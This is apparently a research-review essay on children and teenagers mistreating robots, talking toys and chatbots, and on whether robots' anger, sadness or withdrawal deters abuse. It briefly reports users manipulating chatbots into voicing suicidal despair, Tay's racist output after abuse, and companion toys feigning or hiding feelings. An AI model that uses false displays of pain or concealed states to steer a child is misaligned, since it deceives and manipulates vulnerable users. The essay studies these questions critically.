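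Children can also get each other more agitated when an adult is present. In one Curio group, Nina, Sofia and Ivy wanted to stop a song the toy was playing. They repeatedly told it to go to sleep, louder each time, while shaking and banging it. This looks a little like the third and fourth stages. But the girls had an obvious grievance because the toy wouldn't stop, whereas the mall robot was only trying to get past.

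### Teenagers and chatbots

Children can't kick a chatbot, and they usually don't use one in a crowd of other children, but some still mistreat it. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of children using chatbots that run on language models. In 12 of these studies, Jayathilake and Ma found what they call "paradoxical social-moral responses". Children said please and thank you to chatbots and valued being listened to, but also manipulated and verbally abused them without remorse. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that respect and cruelty coexist in the same population, and that the full combination appears only in adolescence.

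The cruelty is less well documented than the figure of 12 suggests. Most of these studies concern politeness, feeling heard, or children's sense that the AI is cleverer than they are. Only one reports deliberate abuse, and Jayathilake and Ma do not cite it for politeness, so the contrast between politeness and cruelty comes from comparing different groups of children. A teenager could easily thank a chatbot for help with homework and torment it an hour later, but Jayathilake and Ma cite no study in which the same children did both.

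The single study is Yu, Sharma and colleagues' *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024). In April 2024 they collected 712 posts and 8,533 comments from Reddit's public discussion forums. They kept the 181 that were relevant and seemed to come from teenagers, judging by an age shown beside the username or remarks such as "I am 13". They also interviewed seven teenagers and 13 parents, but their account of chatbot abuse comes from the Reddit posts.

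Most of the posts that Yu and colleagues classed as risky behaviour involved torturing or bullying chatbots. One user described having "intentionally gaslit and antagonized" a character on Character.ai, a service where people talk to invented personalities. Gaslighting means manipulating somebody into doubting their own memory or judgement. Another user reported manipulating an AI "into having suicidal thoughts" and then going back to flirting with it. The researchers paraphrased all the quotations to protect the users' identities, so these may not be the teenagers' exact words.

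The study shows that some teenagers do this but provides little evidence of how many. Yu and colleagues don't report how many posts the category contained, and even all 181 posts would be a poor sample of teenagers in general, because people who post about tormenting a chatbot are probably prouder of it than those who keep quiet. This is also a reason to be cautious about the finding that most of the teenagers showed no remorse or didn't care. The dismissive comment quoted to support that finding, "Why would anyone be interested in that?", was about explicit AI content, not cruelty.

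Emotional support was the most common use in the same set of posts. Teenagers called Character.ai "free therapy" and wrote that they could talk there without burdening anyone or being judged. Freedom from judgement may also make cruelty easier, because a user can say anything to a chatbot without losing a friend. The user who flirted with the AI after making it suicidal evidently didn't expect it to resent them.

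Another explanation, from Jayathilake and Ma, is that some children abuse a chatbot to regain control after its speed and accuracy have made them feel "like an idiot". This is possible, but that remark comes from a separate study of younger pupils trying out ChatGPT. Yu and colleagues don't mention such a feeling in their account of the abuse. They say only that users deliberately manipulated the AI to get particular responses, which would fit curiosity and enjoyment just as well as a wish to dominate.

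Yu and colleagues also don't report whether the teenagers who tormented chatbots thought the chatbots could feel. One teenager who wrote about chatbots' human-like responses added, "I am aware it was designed to respond to me in that way." If the tormentors thought the same, they may have felt they were playing a villain in a game or testing a fictional character's limits. The content can still be worrying, especially when it involves suicide, but the teenagers would not have been mistreating something they believed could suffer.

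The claim that only adolescents deliberately abuse chatbots is the weakest part of the review. It rests on one study of 13- to 17-year-olds, which could not have found the behaviour in anyone younger. Most of the other studies involved one or a few short sessions, usually with an educational chatbot, and a child reading a story with a tutor while researchers watch has little opportunity to be cruel. Jayathilake and Ma also stopped searching in August 2025, two months before the Curio sessions, in which younger children were openly hostile to their toys. Teenagers may be the only ones who try to persuade a chatbot to doubt itself, which takes more skill than calling it an idiot.

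### Would more empathy, or a more human-like machine, stop it?

Empathy seems to restrain some children. IEEE Spectrum recounts an informal test by the American radio programme Radiolab, which asked children to hold three things upside down: a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby, which is a furry electronic toy that protests loudly in that position. The children held the Barbie for a long time and quickly let the hamster go. They said they worried about hurting the Furby, even though they knew it was just a toy. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* cites research on people more generally, in which empathic concern for a robot made them hesitate more before striking it.

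But the Radiolab children did something unpleasant because an adult had asked them to, while the mall children chose to do it and had their friends with them. The same child might behave differently in each situation, and a child who hesitates may still go ahead. Understanding what someone feels also doesn't always make a person kinder, because it can help them choose the words that will upset that person most. For example, the teenager who steered a chatbot towards despair needed some idea of what causes it.

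Darling suggests that people may learn empathy for other beings as they get older. That may be true of empathy for people and animals, but it wouldn't necessarily protect robots. The studies of Robovie, Momo and Drew found that older children are less likely than younger ones to think that a robot can feel or that mistreating it is wrong. A child could therefore grow kinder and still become more willing to kick a robot, because they no longer believe it can feel.

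Another proposal is to make the machine more human-like, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people were less willing to turn off a robot that seemed agreeable and intelligent. According to *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018), people also feel more empathy for robots that closely resemble humans than for mechanical-looking ones. This evidence suggests that children would be less likely to abuse a companion with a warm voice and a personality than a speaker without them.

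Yet human-like machines attract plenty of abuse. *Verbal Disinhibition* also reports that in earlier studies, verbal abuse made up from 10% to more than 40% of what people said to artificial agents. One of its examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 with the persona of a cheerful teenage girl. Users sent it a lot of abuse, and because Tay learned from its conversations, it was producing racist and sexist messages within 16 hours. Another example is a 2007 video in which staff of the website DVICE hit and strangled Pleo, the robot dinosaur, and smashed it against a table. They laughed throughout, even though Pleo's makers had designed its reactions to arouse empathy.

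Researchers analysed 283 conversations between users and Cleverbot, a chatbot that long predates ChatGPT, and found more verbal aggression and more sexual comments when the chatbot seemed more human. They warned that this doesn't show cause and effect, because they did not vary how human it seemed. Users' insults might have drawn livelier, more human-sounding replies, for example.

These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Turning off a robot resembles killing it, and human-like qualities may make people reluctant to do that. Teasing it or swearing at it is more like a conversation, which human-like qualities make more rewarding. Most of these studies involved adults, who generally don't think robots can feel much, but the mall interviews at least show that children can mistreat a robot even when they see it as human-like.

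A human-like machine also gives an angry child someone to blame. In 12 of the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children explained a chatbot's failures in human terms, saying it was hungry, tired, scared, stupid or "not listening". A child may let a toy rest if they think it is tired, but thinking it is ignoring them gives them a reason to shout. When Grem wouldn't tell Nina a story, she shook it repeatedly and asked, "Are you awake now?" She eventually concluded, "Yeah, this thing does not work." She may well have been calmer thinking it was broken than thinking it was asleep or rude.

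Toymakers might therefore prevent more hostility by fixing the microphone and letting children interrupt than by giving the toy a richer personality. Joon and Malik, two of the boys in the Curio sessions, said that Alexa interrupted less and responded faster than their toy. Joon thought an Alexa inside a stuffed animal would be fine. The boys objected to a toy that wouldn't stop talking, not to talking toys in general.

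### When the child is alone

A child alone in a bedroom with a companion AI has none of the five social guides. If other children cause much of the escalation, this child should be less likely to go from a rude remark to serious cruelty. But the mall interviews suggest that much of the mistreatment would remain, since more than half of the children gave enjoyment or curiosity as their reason. Children can feel both without company, and they can also get angry on their own at a toy that doesn't listen.

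A child alone with a machine, as in a bedroom with the door closed, also has no adult nearby, and the mall children were roughest when no adult was near. Adults can help children as well as restrain them. Elias and Owen couldn't make their Curio toy go to sleep until an adult gave them more guidance, and at home they might have gone on shouting at it or hit it. Other children can help too. At another point, the boys gave up trying to silence the toy and asked it for jokes, and this briefly went well.

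How long a child has had the robot also matters. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita studied children from their first encounter with a robot, when it was still a novelty. A child at home may own the same companion for months. Curiosity about its reactions could fade, and the child might grow fond of it or not want to break it. But mocking the toy as a private joke could also become a habit, with no other children waiting for a turn.

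Studies of the home haven't yet shown which of these effects is stronger. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) includes an experiment on children's aggression towards a home robot, a smart speaker or a tablet, and on parents' concern about it. But the researchers decided in advance which cases would involve aggression, so the experiment cannot show what makes children aggressive.

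A child who is alone with a chatbot may still have an audience. The teenagers in the study by Yu and colleagues described on Reddit what they had done to their chatbots, and one parent reported that a child had built a racist chatbot and found it amusing to show it to friends and even to his parents. A screenshot can later bring the laughter and encouragement that the mall children got on the spot. The chatbot normally can't detect whether a cruel message is a performance for a group chat or something the child would never want another person to see.

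## Does it work for the machine to show pain, plead or get angry?

Anger seems to work a little. In the best experiment, children blocked an angry robot's path less often than a calm robot's, though they did not clearly spend less time in its way. Pleading and looking sad have worked less well with children who are already tormenting a machine, though a robot's cries can make adults kinder in a laboratory. Part of the problem is that many of these children want a reaction, and a machine that cries or shouts gives them one.

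### Words that did not stop the children

Polite, strong and emotional words all seem to have done little to protect the robot in the Osaka mall. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) reach this conclusion in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, where they review earlier attempts to protect robots. Brščić and Kanda had both worked on the mall project.

Appeals to pity have also worked poorly. An earlier team led by Scheeff found that boys were sometimes aggressive towards its social robot. Angry expressions calmed the boys somewhat, while other emotional expressions tended to make their behaviour worse. This evidence is anecdotal, but it helped give Nishiwaki and colleagues the idea of trying anger.

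In 2015 Brščić and colleagues had instead programmed the mall robot to run away. According to IEEE Spectrum, the system estimates the risk of abuse from how long someone has been interacting with the robot, how crowded the area is, and whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres, roughly the height of a 10-year-old. When the risk gets too high, the robot heads for a taller person or a busier part of the mall, so that an adult can step in.

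Escaping to a parent did reduce abuse, but the robot had to abandon its patrol each time. The method relies on children behaving better when an adult is close, and works even if they don't care how the robot feels. A talking toy can't use it because it can't move to a parent on its own.

### Building an angry robot

To find out what an angry robot should look like, Nishiwaki and colleagues showed ten members of their laboratory videos of real robot abuse. They asked each of them how they would behave if they were the robot and were angry. (Some suggested calling the police, which the researchers did not count as an expression of anger.) The answers fell into three groups, and colleagues then acted them out so that the team could copy the gestures and voices:

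- Furious anger is loud, fast and high-pitched. The robot turns left and right on the spot, swings its arm as if shaking somebody off, and says things like "Get out of the way, now!"
- Quiet anger is the manner of someone trying to hold back and about to explode. The robot looks down to avoid the child's eyes, moves its arm as if swinging a clenched fist, and complains in a louder, lower voice that it is really getting angry.
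- Scolding anger imitates an annoyed kindergarten teacher. The robot points at the child and lectures, for example by saying that bullying may seem funny but that the victim almost always finds it unpleasant.

The scolding lines explain how bullying affects somebody else, as induction does. But the researchers made them slightly too difficult for a child, because an earlier study had found that people were less willing to abuse a robot that seemed intelligent. So the experiment is a poor test of whether a clear explanation would work.

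The robot did not go straight from calm to furious. Its software kept an anger score between 0 and 100 and changed it according to whether somebody was in the way:

- after *t* seconds of blocking, new score = old score + 2*t*, up to a maximum of 100;
- after *t* seconds without blocking, new score = old score − 0.5*t*, down to a minimum of 0.

When the score was below 65, the robot stayed calm and asked the child to move. It showed mild anger from 65 and strong anger from 95. If the score started at zero, a child had to block the robot for 32.5 seconds to see mild anger and 47.5 seconds to see strong anger. Once the score reached 100, the robot returned to mild anger 10 seconds after the child stopped blocking it and became calm after 70 seconds.

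The score rises four times as fast as it falls because human anger tends to build quickly and fade slowly. A child who stepped away briefly and came back would find the robot still acting angry. The researchers chose the numbers by hand and made the robot act angry fairly quickly so that the experiment wouldn't take too long. They think a robot in ordinary use should be much more patient.

### What the children did

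Twenty-three children aged 7 to 9 took part individually in a laboratory in Japan. Each child did simple arithmetic for six minutes, then took a six-minute break in another room, where a Robovie robot was patrolling. A student from the laboratory stood in front of the robot to show how it reacted, then asked the child to try. Once the child had seen the robot's full reaction, the student sat in a corner and told the child to do whatever they liked. If the child was ignoring the robot three or five minutes into the session, the student came over and encouraged them to try again.

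Each child went through this four times, once with a robot that stayed calm and once with each kind of anger, in an order that varied between children. A new hat and name tag made the same robot look like a different one each time. The researchers recorded how often and for how long the child blocked the robot while the student was sitting in the corner. Afterwards they interviewed the children and noted which words the children used for each robot.

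| Robot | Average number of times a child blocked it | Children who called it angry | Scary | Kind or polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4.65 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Furious | 2.91 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Quietly angry | No significant difference from calm | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Scolding | No significant difference from calm | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Furious anger reduced the number of times children blocked the robot by more than a third, but no kind of anger significantly reduced the total time they spent blocking it. The researchers think this is partly because some children stood in front of the robot for a very long time whatever it did. Four other children blocked the robots for less than ten seconds in total across all four breaks. If fury helped, it probably helped mostly with the children between these two extremes.

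The furious robot differed significantly from the calm one, but not from the quiet or scolding ones. With only 23 children, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect of scolding, so the experiment does not show that fury works but scolding doesn't.

The student's part in the experiment makes the result harder to interpret, because an adult had told the children to block the robot and then encouraged them to carry on. That may have made the robot's anger look like part of a show, in which case anger might work better on a child who started without permission. But some children may have blocked the robot only because they were asked to, and those children probably stop more readily when a robot shouts at them. Nishiwaki and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have been copying the student, but point out that children in the mall also started by copying others, and that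 most children in the laboratory paid him almost no attention once he sat down.

The children's behaviour was also very mild. Most just stood there, and the worst behaviour was something like putting a hand over the robot's eyes or staring into its face. Nishiwaki and colleagues describe anger as a deterrent against escalation, but hardly any children escalated in any of the four conditions, so we can't tell from their experiment whether anger would have stopped a child who was about to kick.

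### Scary, and therefore interesting

Nobody knows exactly why fury worked. Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that it frightened the children. Nine children called the furious robot scary, but seven said the same about the scolding robot, and the researchers did not ask the children to rate their fear.

If fear is the explanation, furious anger is a form of power assertion that the robot can't enforce. One child had already noticed this: "Robots do not hit, but a person might." Six minutes with an angry robot may be too short for a child to learn that nothing follows the anger, but a child who owns one has months to find out.

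In the interviews, 13 of the 23 children said they were curious about the robot's behaviour or amused by it. One said, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say." Another felt sorry for the robot but gave "priority to curiosity". A third was a little amused when the robot got angry. One child, who had been eagerly blocking the robot, lay down in front of it and pretended to sleep.

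The children had noticed the signs of distress. Fifteen said that at least some of the robots seemed troubled, but only four said they felt sorry for them. Two said they didn't, and one of those two thought it "perfectly fine if robots are in trouble".

These remarks suggest that a reaction can reward the behaviour it is supposed to stop. If a child blocks a robot to see what it will do, shouting satisfies that curiosity, and a more impressive outburst gives the child more reason to do it again. An outburst can also scare children off, and it can have both effects on the same child, as it apparently did on the one who was scared but wanted to hear more. In this experiment fear seems to have had the stronger effect on average, but only with the furious robot and only on how often children got in the way.

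Children's curiosity might wear off if the robot always gave the same answer. Nishiwaki and colleagues wrote several lines for each kind of anger to avoid repetition, and one child wanted to hear "the various things it would say". A companion that runs on a language model can keep producing new lines, so if the Curio toys had acted angry when children asked them to "get mad", they might have kept those children curious for much longer.

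### May a robot get angry with a child?

Nishiwaki and colleagues do not think their result settles whether robots should get angry. Their main argument in favour is that abusing robots might make people less sensitive to cruelty towards each other, which would matter most in a school with a bullying problem. If abusing robots does have that effect, they think limited anger could be acceptable in such a school, provided that parents and teachers agree and the robot uses it only to stop abuse. They would also have the robot try other methods first and get angry only with children who persistently ignore polite requests.

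They also describe the opposite view, that a robot should never frighten people, even if fear is the best way to stop abuse. On this view, adults should teach children not to mistreat robots, much as they teach them not to mistreat animals. The researchers even mention that the law could ban violence against robots.

One argument for letting robots show anger is that people already accept it in dogs. Anyone who keeps poking a dog expects it to get angry and sees this as natural. Designers already give robots other imitation emotions, so on this view they have no reason to leave out anger.

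The comparison between a toy and a dog is weaker than it looks. A dog growls to protect itself, which gives the child useful warning that it might bite, whereas a toy growls only because a company decided it should, and no bite will follow. The appeal to consistency could also support the opposite conclusion, since someone who dislikes artificial anger could argue that toys should show less artificial affection too.

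A robot's show of anger is meant to change how a child behaves, and Nishiwaki and colleagues ask who would be responsible if it frightened a child too much. They leave the question open and call for careful debate. They wrote every line the robot could say in their own experiment, but the maker of a companion that runs on a language model does not script everything it says.

On present evidence, the case for anger is weak. It prevented fewer than two interruptions per child in each short session, and nine of the 23 children afterwards called the furious robot scary. Frightening some children might be reasonable if a heavy robot were about to fall on somebody, but it is hard to justify when a child has only been rude to a plush rocket.

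### Taking the fun away

Shelly, a robot tortoise from South Korea, becomes boring when children treat it violently. IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn That Robot Abuse Is a Bad Thing* describes a robot big enough for five to seven children to play with at once, with coloured lights in its shell and a head and four limbs that wiggle. If a child hits, kicks or lifts it, the lights go out and it hides inside its shell for 14 seconds. The researchers told children beforehand that Shelly would get scared and hide if they abused it.

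*Designing Shelly, a Robot Capable of Assessing and Restraining Children's Robot Abusing Behaviors* (Ku, Choi et al., 2018) reports that the robot reduced abuse and kept children engaged by hiding for 14 seconds. When it hid for only 7 seconds, abuse increased because children treated the hiding as a reward. When it hid for 28 seconds, the children got bored and left.

Shelly's hiding combined a show of fear with a break in play. The tortoise retreated in the same frightened way whether it stayed hidden for 7 seconds or 14, so the better result at 14 probably came from the longer wait. Children may even have wanted to see the show of fear, since they seem to have hit Shelly more when they could see it again sooner.

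Jason Choi, one of Shelly's designers, draws a similar conclusion. He told IEEE Spectrum that verbal warnings and escapes tend to excite people's curiosity and encourage further abuse, and that it is better to suspend whatever makes the robot attractive. AROUND, another robot from his company, Naver Labs, made warning sounds when people abused it, but the sounds did little good.

The mall robot's escapes reduced abuse, which seems to conflict with Choi's view of escapes. But the mall robot fled towards adults, whereas a robot that rolls away down an empty corridor invites a chase that most children would enjoy.

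Shelly also had help from other children, which a companion in a child's bedroom would lack. The tortoise stopped playing with the whole group when one child hit it, so the others complained and eventually made that child stop. Children who had met Shelly before introduced it to newcomers as a tortoise that you should pet and not hit. In the mall, by contrast, other children seemed to encourage the violence. The evaluation of Shelly was early, however, and the team did not check whether children who learned to be gentle with it were gentler with other robots. The team also noticed that most 2- to 4-year-olds hit Shelly without realising this was wrong until a parent told them.

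The 14-second pause may not suit a toy that talks. Children could see that Shelly had gone into its shell, and they knew why. A plush toy that goes silent looks as if it has crashed, and Nina shook Grem when it didn't respond. A talking companion that stops playing would at least have to explain what it was doing.

Going silent can also be a form of love withdrawal. In 2019 Jorge Gallego Pérez and colleagues tested whether parents' styles of discipline could prevent children from misbehaving towards a social robot. Nishiwaki and colleagues summarise the study as showing that love withdrawal has the potential to counter robot abuse. That is a modest claim, and Nishiwaki's own quietly angry robot, which also turned inward and avoided the child's eyes, made no significant difference. But it kept complaining, so it wasn't simply being cold.

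The example of Shelly suggests another reason love withdrawal might work. A robot that turns cold also stops being fun, and a child may behave better just to get the game back, without minding whether the robot likes them. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could compare a robot that goes silent as if hurt with one that announces a short break in a neutral voice. If the children were responding to the loss of affection, the method would work best on those most attached to the machine, and would start to look like manipulation.

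### Who responds to a sad robot?

Children take a robot's sadness seriously when they are trying to get along with it. Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, had 22 children aged 6 to 11 make a necklace with QTRobot, a 63-centimetre humanoid with a screen for a face. In each of 12 rounds, the child picked a bead and showed it to the robot, a hidden operator made the robot look happy or sad, and the child decided whether to keep the bead.

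The children swapped the bead in 124 of 132 cases when the robot looked sad and kept it in 117 of 132 when it looked happy. The robot made these expressions with its face, its body or both. Using both made no difference, so a frown alone was as effective as a frown with a drooping head and lowered arms.

Zibetti and colleagues avoid calling this empathy. The children may have felt for the robot, but they may also have thought it was asking for another bead, or wanted to keep a pleasant game going. They gave up nothing by swapping a bead, and nobody in the study was being cruel. A sad face shows a child who wants to please the robot what to change, but it also shows a child who wants to upset the robot that they are succeeding.

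Adults can be less willing to mistreat a robot when it shows distress. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments by Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University. In one, people chose between doing a boring task and shaking a robot hard. Most were happy to shake a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds they chose the boring task. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot* reports her warning that companies could exploit this compassion for profit.

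Wieringa's participants, like the Radiolab children with the Furby, had no particular wish to hurt a robot, but the mall children attacked one for fun. Pleading may therefore work on people who would rather not hurt anything but do little to stop those who enjoy it.

A distressed robot might still bring other people to its defence. *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 48 adults and Cozmo, a small toy robot with an expressive face. Each participant did a memory task alongside a man secretly working for the researchers. Whenever he made a mistake, he took it out on Cozmo, first calling it a "stupid toy" and worse, and later shaking it and knocking it over. Depending on the condition, Cozmo ignored him, acted sad and then angry, or looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds.

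Of the 48 participants, 45 set Cozmo upright again, 38 of them in front of the man, but nobody told him outright to stop. Cozmo's reaction made no significant difference to how many people helped, but they rated the verbal mistreatment higher on a 7-point scale when it shut down (6.63) than when it acted sad and angry (5.13) or didn't react (5.06). They also reported more distress after the shutdown than after the emotional display.

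The emotional display did no better than silence on these measures. In five of the explanations, participants complained that the robot was annoying, and all of them had heard its angry noises. Tan and colleagues suggest that an angry robot may look able to defend itself. Nishiwaki and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that a robot's emotional reactions can get bystanders to intervene, but that claim is stronger than the results support.

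Other robots' reactions may matter more than those of the robot being abused. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* reports a 2020 experiment by Connolly and colleagues at Yale, in which a participant, a researcher posing as a second participant and three Cozmo robots built things out of blocks. One Cozmo kept making mistakes, and the researcher insulted it, shook it and threw it across the table. Each time, it looked sad and shut down for 10 seconds. Participants were more likely to step in if the other two Cozmos turned towards it and looked sad too than if they did nothing.

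The other robots' sadness did not make participants feel more empathy for the victim or think it was suffering worse abuse. Participants may have taken the sadness as a sign that the group disapproved, which made objecting easier. The researcher also pointed out that the robots looked sad, which was a strong hint. Because the victim reacted the same way throughout, the experiment doesn't show whether its own distress helped.

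These bystanders were all adults watching a stranger misbehave. Vázquez, who worked on both experiments, expects that children would often help too, especially if they know that bystanders can make a difference, but neither experiment tested this. When a child is alone with a companion, there are no bystanders, so the effect of such a display depends on the child's own sympathy. In the anger experiment, only four of 23 children mentioned any.

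### From a blocked path to a cruel conversation

Blocking a robot's path differs from being cruel to a companion in conversation. When Robovie acted angry, it made a specific request that the child could meet by stepping aside. A child who types "you're stupid and nobody likes you" has nothing to stop doing, because the insult is over as soon as they send it. The robot could also keep patrolling while a child was being silly, whereas a chatbot can only send another message, which may be what the child wanted.

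Much of Robovie's display of anger was also physical. It shouted, spun round and swung its arm at children standing right in front of it. An angry paragraph on a phone or a raised voice from a teddy bear is unlikely to be as frightening, but could be just as entertaining. The teenagers who wrote on Reddit about getting chatbots to express despair were not put off by these displays, which they had gone to some trouble to produce.

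A companion could copy Robovie's anger score, adding points for each hostile message instead of each second of blocking. But Robovie only had to detect whether somebody was standing in front of it, and it still failed to react to the children who followed behind. Hostility in speech is much harder to recognise. A toy that hears "killing rocks" when a boy says he wants to kill Grok could also hear a threat when a child is talking about rocks, and respond angrily.

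## What can a companion truthfully say when a child asks whether it hurts?

A toy that only plays recorded lines can truthfully say that nothing hurts it. A companion that runs on a language model can say much the same about being dropped or squeezed, but the answer is less certain when a child asks whether an insult hurt its feelings. "Probably not" is the most accurate answer, though a young child could easily hear it as "maybe".

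### Four possible answers

Suppose a child shakes a plush dragon, calls it stupid and then asks, "Did that hurt?" The dragon could make any of four claims, and whether each is true depends partly on what is inside it:

| Claim | Toy with a fixed script | Companion that runs on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| "That hurts me" | False | Almost certainly false about the shaking, unsupported about the insult |
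| "I feel nothing" | True | Probably true, but more certain than the evidence allows |
| "Nobody knows for certain" | Misleading | True, but leaves out what most researchers think |
| "In our story the dragon is sad" | True if the child knows it is a story | True on the same condition |

A scripted toy can truthfully say that it doesn't hurt. When a Furby protests at being upside down, a sensor has set off a recording, and nothing else in the toy leaves room for doubt. Answering "Nobody knows for certain" would teach the child to wonder whether a simple machine has feelings.

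If the companion runs on a language model, the answer depends on whether the child means the shaking or the insult. The model usually runs on a company's computers, not inside the dragon, so it can't detect shaking unless the dragon has a motion sensor. Even then, the model may only receive a line of text in the conversation reporting that the toy is moving. The insult does reach the model and changes what it writes next. So if a language model could be hurt at all, "you're stupid" would be more likely to hurt it than a punch.

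A companion's statements about its feelings are poor evidence of whether it is hurt. Its model learned from human writing, in which people often say that insults hurt, and its developer then trained it to answer in particular ways. It could therefore say "that hurt" or "I feel nothing" whether or not the statement was true.

The same model can give either answer, depending on the prompt. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) describes experiments by Berg and colleagues in which GPT, Claude and Gemini models frequently reported subjective experience when a prompt directed them to their own processing, but almost always denied it when given other prompts. Berg and colleagues also found that a Llama model was more likely to claim to be conscious when they suppressed features they associated with deception or role-play. This could mean that the denials are deception or role-play,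 although such features may affect much else in a model's answers. *No Reliable Evidence* instead examined models' internal activity to test whether they were truthful about their own sentience, and found no reliable evidence of self-reported sentience.

Expert opinion is more useful here than models' statements about themselves. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having one's own viewpoint on the world, which covers seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain. The median researcher thought there was a 1% chance that an AI system already had subjective experience, a 25% chance that one would by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. The researchers' average for 2024 was much higher than their median, at 12%,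 because a minority thought it fairly likely that an AI system already had subjective experience.

The AI researchers surveyed are not necessarily experts on consciousness, and most of them thought that neuroscientists and psychologists should have a large say in the question. Language models have advanced a great deal since May 2024, so the same researchers might give higher figures today. But a system could have some kind of experience without being able to feel hurt, so the chance that an insult hurts it should be lower than the chance that it experiences anything.

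"Nobody knows for certain" is therefore true of language models, but it leaves out that most researchers surveyed thought pain very unlikely. A child who hears only that nobody knows whether the dragon is in pain may worry, just as someone who hears that nobody knows for certain whether a bridge is safe will probably not cross it.

A companion can truthfully say that the dragon in a story is sad, just as anyone can say that Cinderella was sad to miss the ball. This stops being harmless if the child asks, "But are you really sad?" and the companion stays in character. It is also questionable when the companion starts the story. A child who slaps a toy and hears "the dragon is crying now" hasn't agreed to play anything and has little reason to think the crying is fiction.

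### When is a pretend feeling a deception?

Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether a machine that acts hurt is deceiving anyone. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who have long criticised the use of robots as companions for children, argued in 2021 that a robot can deceive people without anybody intending it to. If a toy's whimpering leads a child to believe that it suffers, the child has a false belief even if the designer only wanted the toy to be charming. The Sharkeys think such deception is wrong because of the harm it does, for example when people trust a robot too much or become so attached to it that they neglect other people.

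Boden and colleagues take a similar position in their principles for robotics. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) quotes their rule that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that "their machine nature should be transparent". Under this rule, the dragon could not say "that hurts me", at least if the maker put the line there to influence the child.

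The philosopher John Danaher thinks that critics have run together different kinds of deception. In a 2020 paper he distinguished three:

- *External state deception* misleads somebody about the world outside the robot, as when a toy says that the shops are shut and they aren't.
- *Superficial state deception* signals a feeling or ability that the robot doesn't have.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals something that the robot does have, as when a toy closes its eyes and appears to sleep while its microphone goes on recording.

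Danaher is most troubled by robots hiding their internal states, which he compares to betrayal. He doubts that a robot's show of feeling should count as deception. He argues that we judge other people's feelings by their behavior because we can't look inside them, so if a robot consistently behaved as though it had feelings, we would have the same grounds for believing it had them.

A toy's "ow" does badly even by that standard. Someone who is really hurt doesn't usually go back to a cheerful joke about fish one second later, or stop hurting because a question is phrased differently. The models in the experiments by Berg and colleagues lacked the consistency that Danaher's argument requires. But if a language model ever did have feelings, training it to say "I feel nothing" would conceal them, which is the kind of deception Danaher considers worst.

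Other writers defend pretence as long as everyone involved knows it is pretence. Mark Coeckelbergh compares robots to stage magic, in which the performer and the audience create an illusion together, and nobody accuses the magician of lying about sawing a woman in half. This resembles the argument about actors and King Lear that Herbert Clark made for robots in general, and it fits a child who says the dragon is sad because a knight stole its cave.

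Collins goes further. Van Straten and colleagues report that she objects to critics leaving words such as "deception" and "vulnerability" undefined, and asks them to consider how people may benefit from being convinced that a robot is alive. But someone who is convinced isn't pretending, so she is defending a useful false belief. That is much harder to accept when a child asks sincerely and the answer comes from the company that profits from the belief.

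The pretence argument depends on whether the child knows that it is pretence. Adults at a magic show know they are watching tricks, but a 4-year-old who is given a talking bear may have no idea that its feelings are a performance. Researchers have had trouble establishing how far children are pretending when they talk about robots' feelings. It is probably fairest to let the child start the story and to have the companion stop pretending whenever the child seriously asks. Whether it is ever acceptable to use a child's belief in the toy's feelings to change the child's behaviour is a separate question, more about manipulation than truth.

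### What happens when children hear that a robot can't feel?

In earlier studies, telling children the truth about a robot often failed to change how they saw it. Van Straten and colleagues review three of these studies. In one, researchers explained a robot's technology to children and let them control it, but the children felt just as much companionship with it. In another, children watched somebody program a robot and still credited it with feelings and free will. In the third, researchers introduced a robot as either a machine or a friend, which made no difference to whether children said it could think or feel.

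Van Straten and colleagues suspected that these explanations had addressed the wrong belief. A child can accept that people built and control a robot, yet still believe that it has a mind. So the researchers decided to tell children specifically that the robot could not think, feel or understand other people.

They tested this on 144 children aged 8 and 9 at Dutch primary schools. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, which chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. A hidden operator controlled it, and it said the same things to every child. An experimenter sitting beside them interrupted 14 times. She talked to half of the children about something unrelated, such as fairy tales or football on television, and explained to the other half what Nao lacked. After Nao asked about the child's favourite colour, she said that machines don't like or dislike anything.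 After it mentioned that people are happy when they win, she said that robots are plastic and wires and that "Nao doesn't feel anything!" Later she turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on talking as if the child were still in front of it.

A second researcher then asked the children how far they agreed with statements about Nao, on a scale from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely"):

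| What the statements were about | Heard unrelated remarks | Heard what Nao lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao has thoughts, choices and emotions | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Being with Nao felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| I feel close to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 |
| I can trust Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 |

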